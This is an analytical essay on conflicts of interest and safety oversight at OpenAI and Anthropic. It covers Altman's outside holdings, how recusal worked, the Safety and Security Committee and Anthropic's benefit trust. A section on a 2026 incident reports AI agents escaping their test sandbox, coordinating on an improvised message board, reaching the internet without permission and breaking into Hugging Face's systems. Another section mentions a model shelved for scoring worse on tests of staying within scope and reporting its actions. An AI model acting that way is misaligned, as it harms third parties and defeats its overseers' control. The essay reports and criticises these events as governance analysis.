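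Altman agreed to raise the communication problem with D'Angelo, but Toner later learned that he had not tried to solve it. She inferred that he and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. In posts after his return, however, Altman (2023) wrote that D'Angelo had always been open about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had even offered to leave. He also wrote that OpenAI had found it helpful to have a customer on the board. Altman may have changed his mind since April or wanted to make peace with the only director who remained from the old board.

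D'Angelo's conflict was real even if Toner was right about the motives. As a director he could learn about unreleased OpenAI products that Poe would have to compete with, and Quora had an interest in what OpenAI charged for its models. It would have been harder to tell whether he stood to gain from a safety delay. A three-month wait for a new ChatGPT model might have sent users to Poe, but Poe would also have had to wait for the model. The board's test, which was whether a company trained its own models, was clear and easy to apply but covered none of these interests.

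Partial recusal would have been sensible. D'Angelo could have stayed out of decisions about Quora's contract and plans for competing chatbots, while still voting on safety and on the chief executive. A broader recusal would have risked the board's independence. If he had stepped out of the vote on Altman, only three of the four signatures for removal would have remained. If Sutskever had also stepped out because of his shares, only Toner's and McCauley's would have been left. Altman could then have kept his job because of the recusals, without persuading any director that he deserved it.

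OpenAI's leaders also wanted Toner to go. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safeguards and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He supported her removal at one point, and so did Brockman. There were reasonable arguments against both Toner and D'Angelo, but if both had left, McCauley would have been the only outside director.

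The board had been more forgiving with Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023 who also worked for Musk. In July 2022, she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins, which a news outlet was about to report. Several directors wanted her to leave, but the board voted to keep her. Brockman testified that he had argued for keeping her partly because she helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI. Zilis said she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was on the board. She left when Musk launched a competing lab.

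Musk had no such lab in 2022, so her conflict was less direct than D'Angelo's became. But Brockman kept her because she was useful to OpenAI's management, which has little to do with whether she could judge its decisions impartially. D'Angelo was useful to the board, though management may have welcomed this less. He looked into the Startup Fund because of questions he heard at dinner from founders and investors, who belonged to the same small industry that created his conflict of interest.

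## How did recusal work when OpenAI dealt with companies its leaders own?

Recusal at OpenAI kept Sam Altman out of the final decisions on deals with companies he partly owned, but he could still suggest those deals, recommend them and, in one case, help negotiate the terms. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion.

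Altman owns no direct shares in OpenAI. He has said he doesn't want wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*). But having no direct shares makes his outside holdings matter more. If OpenAI overpays Helion, Altman gains as an owner of Helion and loses very little at OpenAI. Larry Ellison, by contrast, would have lost something as an Oracle stockholder if Oracle had overpaid for NetSuite.

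### Altman brings Helion to the board

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, after recruiting it into Y Combinator, which he ran at the time. He put $375 million of his own money into the company in 2021 and now owns about a third of it, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement about future energy supplies in 2024, while he was running OpenAI and chairing Helion. He told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has never bought or received power from Helion, and Altman described the agreement as a way to have the option of doing so later.

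By the time he stepped aside, OpenAI's directors already knew that their chief executive wanted a deal with Helion.

### The $500 million proposal

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had also wanted OpenAI to invest in Helion. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises the report, he proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round expected to reach $1 billion. Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises to demonstrate its technology. The deal would have raised Helion's valuation from $5.4 billion in January 2025 to about $35 billion, and the paper value of Altman's stake from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion.

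Altman had recused himself from formal decisions about Helion, but his push for the investment made some employees uneasy. Staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some avoided an internal channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

OpenAI decided not to invest. This is the best evidence that the company could refuse Altman on a matter worth billions to him, although the published accounts don't reveal who made the decision. The decision also looks sensible. Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion in June 2026, according to *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, $500 million would have bought about 3.2% of the company, compared with 1.4% at $35 billion.

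Even the lower price came partly from investors with ties to OpenAI. Thrive Capital, which led the round, is a major investor in OpenAI, and Business Today describes it as closely associated with Altman. Altman had also asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while it was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. An investor in that position might hesitate to refuse Altman a favour. OpenAI's recusal rules would probably not cover such a request, because OpenAI itself had no decision to make.

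### Did OpenAI agree to buy Helion's power in 2026?

OpenAI seems to have obtained a right to buy power from Helion in March 2026, but not to have placed a firm order. Reports disagree about how far the companies had got. On 23 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described "advanced talks" in which OpenAI would initially secure 12.5% of Helion's output. The plan was for 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035, but the companies still had many conditions to meet, including choosing a site. Helion said that day that it had announced no new customers beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor, according to Lamba.

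The Wall Street Journal's April report, however, described an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Altman's testimony in May supports this account. He said he knew of a second agreement from March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. Helion still referred to a "potential deal" that month, probably because the larger purchase remained under negotiation.

Helion could not supply nearly that much power soon. Its first commercial plant, Orion, should eventually produce 50 megawatts, a thousandth of 50 gigawatts. Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that a Helion executive acknowledged in the summer that the plant would not reach full output in 2028. Two plasma physicists also published papers that year questioning Helion's approach. Helion argues in response that its machine can recover energy more efficiently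 than they assume.

OpenAI's contract may help Helion long before Helion delivers any electricity. According to Business Today, Helion has mentioned the contract to prospective investors, whose money would raise the value of Altman's shares. It's hard to know how much difference the contract made, since other organisations have also backed Helion. Microsoft agreed to buy its power in 2023, and in October 2026 the US government planned to invest $175 million in the company, according to Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*.

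Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as OpenAI and Helion explored a larger partnership. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* notes that he had made a similar move at the nuclear company Oklo the year before. Leaving ended his duty as a director to get the best deal for Helion, but he kept his shares, so he still had a financial reason to want that deal.

### What Altman meant by recusal

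At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman what his recusal had meant in practice. Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms," according to GeekWire.

Those are two points in a process that can last months. Before the first, somebody has to suggest the deal and persuade colleagues to take it seriously, as Altman did in 2022 and again with the $500 million proposal. Between the two, staff study the technology and negotiate the price. When he left Helion's board, Altman had described his recusal more broadly, writing that he would "still be recused from negotiations", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. His answer in court may have been an incomplete summary given under hostile questioning. But OpenAI has not published its conflict policy, so outsiders cannot check which description matches it.

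By either description, Altman could propose a deal. Unlike people hearing an outside salesman's proposal, the employees who assess his work for him and know what he hopes they will conclude. Some of them still doubted Helion's technology, to their credit, but a recusal rule shouldn't depend on staff showing that much courage.

Altman's ordinary work at OpenAI could also have improved Helion's chances, even if he never mentioned the company. He acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion, which hoped to sell energy. For example, a chief executive who decided that OpenAI needed 50 gigawatts of new carbon-free power by 2035 would have made a company promising exactly that look much more attractive. To remove this influence, OpenAI would have had to put somebody else in charge of energy,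 or Altman would have had to sell his shares.

Altman's narrow version of recusal may still satisfy Delaware law. Section 144 can protect a deal that an interested director negotiated if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. The rules Oracle eventually adopted for the NetSuite purchase were much stricter and would have barred Ellison from pitching the deal to employees.

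### Negotiating with Reddit

Altman's part in OpenAI's May 2024 deal with Reddit went further. The deal let OpenAI use Reddit's content, and GeekWire puts its value at $200 million. Altman's holdings in Reddit were worth more than $600 million when the company went public earlier that year, so a 10% rise in the share price would have earned him about $60 million.

Molo accused Altman of leading the negotiations despite an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that the deal had come out of mediation under a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve any final terms. Reuters reported that he called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

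The board may have had a good reason to involve Altman if Reddit was threatening to sue, because OpenAI needed a negotiator who understood the dispute. The directors also evidently knew about his interest in Reddit. But it is odd to call the arrangement a recusal, because a negotiator learns what the other side will accept and decides which compromises to bring back, so the directors may see only one version of the deal. They could have used his knowledge by having him brief another negotiator and then stay out of the talks. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025.

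### Talks the board may not hear about

A recusal that begins only at the decision to proceed does not cover earlier conversations. In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he had an interest through his family office. He suggested that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake, and his pitch included building data centres in space. Some OpenAI directors did not know about these talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), which also draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

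The talks did not lead to a deal. If they had, Altman could have shaped the partnership before the directors had occasion to ask him to recuse himself. A board would not want to hear about every idea a chief executive explores, since many come to nothing, but a rule that Altman tell the board before approaching a company he partly owned would have required only one email.

### Who decides when Altman steps out?

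The people who decide in Altman's place may have related interests. The House Oversight Committee noted in its May 2026 letter that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups Altman backed and in Altman's family fund. If Altman left a decision about one of those companies to Brockman, the conflict would largely remain.

OpenAI also has a contract with Cerebras, a chip maker. The court document put Altman's stake in Cerebras at $3.2 million, a tiny amount beside his Helion holding. Reuters valued the computing deal at $10 billion, while the *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion and states that Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own Cerebras shares too. OpenAI named D'Angelo to its safety committee in 2024. A few million dollars may not influence someone as rich as Altman, but the effect on other shareholders depends on the size of their stakes and their other wealth. If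 D'Angelo does own shares, he should stay out of decisions about the chip contract, but his financial interest in any one model release would be indirect and probably small.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. The campaigners point out that Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The partnership gives Taylor a business interest in good relations with OpenAI's management, which his board supervises. The label alone doesn't show how much money is involved or whether Taylor had any part in the arrangement.

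### Was Altman open enough?

Taylor testified at the trial that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*). Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. If they are right, OpenAI had fixed the problem that troubled some directors in 2023, which was that they knew too little about Altman's investments to judge his deals. The refusal to invest in Helion supports this reading.

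Critics are more worried about what happens after disclosure. In its letter of 8 May, the House committee raised the possibility that companies use charitable funds to inflate the value of businesses that an executive partly owns, and asked OpenAI for a briefing and documents by 22 May. Republican attorneys general from ten states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI goes public. They argued that because he owns no OpenAI shares directly, his finances have "only limited alignment" with the company's performance.

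Both inquiries have a political side. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House committee, had supported Musk's work in government, and Musk runs a competing AI company. This is a reason to be careful with the accusations, but most of Altman's holdings either appear in the court document or are ones he confirmed under oath.

Neither inquiry seems to have produced a public finding. The SEC declined to comment in May, and the *OpenAI Report Card* mentioned both inquiries in October without reporting a result. Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the matter either, because the jury found he had sued too late. OpenAI has confidentially filed its first documents for a share sale, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The public version may eventually reveal more, because it should describe OpenAI's dealings with companies its leaders own.

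### If Altman recused himself from a release

All these cases concern purchases, investments and partnerships between OpenAI and a company Altman partly owned, so it is fairly easy to see who should step out. A decision to delay a model has no counterparty, so his Helion shares would probably not count as a conflict, even though Helion benefits if OpenAI keeps needing more electricity. A three-month delay would hardly affect a power agreement that runs to 2035, but a decision to stop building larger models for several years might.

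Under the definition of recusal that Altman gave in court, a chief executive with shares in the lab could propose a launch date for the delayed model in the earlier example, tell the directors that it was safe and question the testers every week, then leave the room before the vote. There is no evidence that Altman has done this with a model.

Refusing a release would also be harder than refusing to invest in Helion was. OpenAI kept $500 million by turning down the investment, and few employees had reason to mind. A board that delays a model gives up revenue and may anger the people who built it.

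The most worrying fact for safety may be that some employees avoided the Helion channel. They had doubts that the decision-makers needed to hear, but they were afraid to put them in writing. A tester who suspects that a model is dangerous could have the same fear, especially at a company that regulators are investigating. The directors might then receive a report without learning that the people who ran the tests disagreed with it.

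## Has OpenAI's safety committee kept its decisions independent?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed some of OpenAI's models, but there is no public case of it stopping a release that managers were determined to make. It may have done so in private, since OpenAI publishes very little about its decisions. In the most serious safety failure OpenAI has disclosed, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, staff below board level made the key choices, and it is unclear whether the committee knew about the problem beforehand.

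### Two delays and no pushback

Most of what outsiders know about the SSC's decisions comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

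Even these critics called Kolter's sworn testimony encouraging, and they rated OpenAI as compliant with the clause that lets the SSC halt a release. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. In the minutes researchers studied, directors of the Israeli state companies also asked for more information far more often than they disagreed with the chief executive.

However, Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used its powers. They also don't know which models it delayed or for how long, and the testimony is hard to weigh without those details. Holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor launched would be strong evidence of independence, but asking for another week to read a test report would be weak evidence. The date of any delay matters too. OpenAI agreed to give the SSC a contractual right of approval only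 in October 2025, so a delay after that would reveal more about how the present arrangement works.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee. It could also mean that the committee has asked only for changes that barely affected the company, or that the launches would have been delayed anyway. A case in which managers objected and the committee prevailed would be better evidence of independence. Kolter's word "requested" is also slightly odd, since a committee with an approval right can withhold its approval, though he may have been describing a polite way of doing that.

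### Eight weeks of warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The timeline below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

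| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July problems |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
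| Early July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own models |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |

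OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what its models had done. The on-call staff in June may have decided reasonably given what they knew, since another team had seen the earlier signs. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in the summary it published the same day.

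Some executives apparently had a chance to act sooner. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper had seen the messages.

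If this account is accurate, a launch date outweighed a safety concern without any director having to vote. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, but it is unclear whether any of these executives was a director. A board recusal rule would not have changed their reply or the decision on 27 June.

### Was the committee told?

The committee's remit covers testing as well as releases. Under the agreement with California, it oversees safety and security processes for "model development and deployment". The inclusion of development matters because the model mainly responsible for the attack was intended only for internal research, so a right to approve releases would not have brought it before the committee.

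The most serious criticism of the SSC that the public evidence supports is that it seems not to have made sure OpenAI had clear rules about who must be told of a warning. It would be unfair to blame part-time directors for a decision by on-call staff, but overseeing such processes had been the committee's job for almost two years. After the incident, the company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes suggest that the old rules were inadequate.

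OpenAI's written safety framework had also fallen out of date. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would approve its framework for model launches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain found that, by September 2026, the document still did not reflect the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power to require safeguards, even though OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

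The framework also lacked specific safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, which OpenAI had meant to add before any model reached that level. In August, the company concluded that its forthcoming Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and it had to design the safeguards while it was already developing Astra. A second framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules, is legally enforceable in California, but it mostly covers models that outsiders can use, so it would have done little about an internal test.

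Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the SSC knew of the earlier warnings. The committee was involved afterwards. On 24 July a spokesperson said OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). But OpenAI's long August summary of the findings does not mention the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a short item on a Chinese news site. The silence may reflect legal advice, since California and Alabama had opened investigations and a US senator was starting another.

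Staff may also have seen the problem as one for the security team alone. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody had intended. The SSC covers both safety and security, so calling the incident a security issue should not have affected the committee's right to know. In practice, though, the way a problem is labeled often determines which team handles it and which managers hear about it.

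The committee's role in the review is awkward because a thorough review would have to cover how well the committee had supervised OpenAI's processes. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was sensible for studying how the agents behaved, but it left out the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the first response to the crash, which matter most for judging human oversight. OpenAI described those events in its own report, but Senator Josh Hawley complained in a letter obtained by Axios that the company had "redacted many important details" from it.

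### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions.

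Management appears to have made the decision, since Jain, who gave the reasons, works for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", but his concern is that a private company made it without any public authority, which would be equally true if the SSC had made it. It is unclear from the public explanation whether the committee ordered the stop, agreed to it or heard about it later.

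If executives made the decision, it shows that they will give up a launch when the tests go badly. That is welcome, and Jackson gives OpenAI credit for it. But they would have made it while several authorities were investigating the company, when another accident would have been very damaging. Because the choice was voluntary, they would also remain free to release the next model. A decision by the SSC would have been better evidence that people outside management can hold the business back.

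The committee may also have influenced the decision without making it. Managers who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw a model before the committee meets. Outsiders could tell whether this happened only if they knew what the committee had seen and when.

GPT-6.1 Astra was fairly easy to give up because customers could keep using an earlier Astra model that had done better on both tests. OpenAI had released that model at the start of September. It would be harder to give up a model that was somewhat dangerous but far more capable than anything else on sale.

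OpenAI also slowed its training over the summer. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it checked its safeguards. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest training run two days later. The restart was as much a safety decision as the pause, but it is unclear who approved it.

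### Part-time members with few staff

The SSC had four members in September 2024: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If nobody else has joined or left, Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 made it five. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the committee helps run the company whose models it approves. Assuming a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need a vote from at least one of those three to halt a release.

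By other measures, the committee looks more independent than the Foundation's full board. Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain listed six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Of the four SSC members named in September 2024, only D'Angelo was on that list, because of Quora's business with OpenAI. Altman has not been on the committee since 2024.

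The *OpenAI Report Card* takes a harsher view of the overlap between the boards, concluding that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and that it was never realistic to expect such a board to put the mission ahead of profit. This seems too strong, because directors who know the business can ask better questions, and there is no public example of the overlap changing a safety decision. But a director who has just approved the PBC's sales targets may find it hard to vote for a delay that would cause the company to miss them. The lack of a public example is also weak reassurance because the committee's votes are private.

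A shortage of staff may be a more immediate problem. Every SSC member is a part-time director, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to work on grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. At the trial, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, answered a question about safety researchers by calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the PBC "ensures safety".

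Taylor's answer makes sense for research, which the PBC is better equipped to do. It makes less sense for oversight, because a committee without its own experts has to rely on the company's account of its own tests. The Foundation could easily afford to hire experts. It planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and ten specialists costing $1 million each would use at most 1% of that. An unpublished contract also requires the PBC to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but staff on loan from the PBC would be checking the work of an employer they expected to return to.

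The PBC's safety teams have also been changing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. Because the company briefs the SSC, such turnover can leave the committee with fewer people it knows well enough to question closely.

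### Three dismissed employees write to the SSC

In October 2026 three safety researchers wrote to the committee, a week after OpenAI fired them. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), warns that the dismissals and the rumours about them have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

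The facts behind the firings are in dispute. Korbak and Balesni say their contacts with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs. Jasmine Wang writes that she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press. OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A lab has to protect confidential information, and outsiders cannot tell whether these employees broke the rules.

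The SSC should be concerned even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. In 2024 the company said the committee would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. Balesni writes that he had coordinated with board members on an effort to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so some researchers could evidently reach directors. If the remaining researchers now think they could be dismissed for such contact, the committee will depend even more on managers.

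The letter also urges OpenAI to keep a promise Altman made in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If those evaluators could speak directly to the SSC, the committee would have a source of information that managers did not control.

### Paul Christiano's two jobs

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked for a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board and whose expertise would help it oversee the PBC. Christiano, who joined that month, fits that description well, but the *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the "bare minimum". It suggests the appointment was a public relations move, since it came during the uproar over Hugging Face and about six weeks before the deadline. That motive may explain the timing, but we can't infer from it how he will vote.

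Christiano would be an unusual choice for a company that wanted a quiet director. On the day he joined, he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members and the company's leaders took the danger. His impression supports OpenAI's side, though he was just starting work with the committee.

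Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, at CAISI, he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. These categories are broad and easy for colleagues to recognise, so nobody has to argue each time about whether he has a conflict.

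The recusal protects CAISI's reputation for fairness. If he helped evaluate a rival's model, that company might worry that an OpenAI director was influencing the result or learning its secrets. But the government loses his help with evaluations, which had been a large part of his work at CAISI. The US Food and Drug Administration faced a similar trade-off when it excluded scientists with ties to industry from its panels.

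OpenAI gains a second committee member with deep technical knowledge, and he owes no duty to the PBC. But his recusal will keep him from seeing the government's latest findings on other companies' models, so his inside knowledge of those models will gradually become dated. He also has two demanding roles, and the committee is already short of time.

The footnote covers only Christiano's government work. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in an OpenAI model and the SSC had to decide what to do, Christiano would be judging a finding by his other employer. The announcement does not say whether he would recuse himself. If he did, Kolter would be the only remaining member who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Neither the announcement nor Christiano's statement mentions whether he still has a financial interest in OpenAI from his years there. Such an interest would be more relevant to a release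 decision than his government job.

### The missing mission report

OpenAI's agreement with California requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The reorganisation closed in late October 2025. OpenAI had published no report by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and how OpenAI responds to incidents.

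Not For Private Gain calls for the mission report to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" and when the SSC has used its powers. It also asks how the committee learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, what staff and money it has, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing how its models work. However, the agreement assigns the report to the PBC, so the public would be reading the company's description of the committee that oversees it.

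## Does choosing directors through people without stock work better at Anthropic?

It works better in one respect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors and own none of its stock, so they have no financial stake in any model. But the ban on owning stock doesn't cover the directors they elect, and the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. One of the Trust's seats on the board was also empty for much of 2026.

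### The trustees elect and the directors decide

Anthropic set up the Trust because it thought ordinary corporate law pushed directors towards investors' interests. When it introduced the Trust, Anthropic explained that stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and that companies often pay directors in shares. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", a body of five trustees who must use their votes to make the company balance profit against its mission.

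The Trust's power comes from one of the five classes of stock in Anthropic's October 2026 filing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders' company | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
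| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic separates money from oversight more cleanly than OpenAI does. No trustee sits on Anthropic's board, so trustees voting to replace directors would not be voting on their own seats. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, also sit on the board they supervise. Unlike the Foundation, the Trust gains nothing when its company's stock goes up.

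However, replacing directors is slow. If the board in the earlier example released the model instead of waiting three months, the trustees could elect new directors, but customers might be using the model before those directors met. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions, with most directors answering to the trustees as well as to stockholders. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

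### A majority that lasted five weeks

The Trust's power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers for Anthropic who helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three. The trustees were due to gain the third seat in November 2024.

Getting a majority of directors into place took much longer. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. By then the board had seven members. The Trust's other appointees were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps, who ran a software company.

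Kreps resigned on 22 May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article.

With all seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three and order a delay if all four agreed. With one of their seats empty, they could at best tie. According to loops, the company's charter before the share sale let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months Dario Amodei, a co-founder with a large stake, could have decided an evenly split vote on a release.

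Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, owning stock does not usually create a conflict by itself, so the exception probably would not have stopped him. There is no public sign that the board ever split this way, but the trustees could have removed the possibility by filling the seat.

### Trustees with conflicts of their own

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Two of them soon left. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he has since become a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Neither had been replaced by the end of May 2024.

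Resigning was a more thorough remedy than recusal, and it suited conflicts that would have kept recurring. But the Trust lost much of its knowledge of AI risk within five months through the departures of Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Matheny, who had worked on national security.

By late October 2026 only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained of the original five. His fellow trustees were:

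- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported

The fifth place was vacant. Anthropic had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs, but he was no longer on the list.

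In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the securities filing that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. Bernanke knows a great deal about how institutions behave in a crisis, which may matter more to a trustee than the ability to read a test report. But the trustees also have to find directors who can read such reports, which is harder without an alignment researcher among the trustees.

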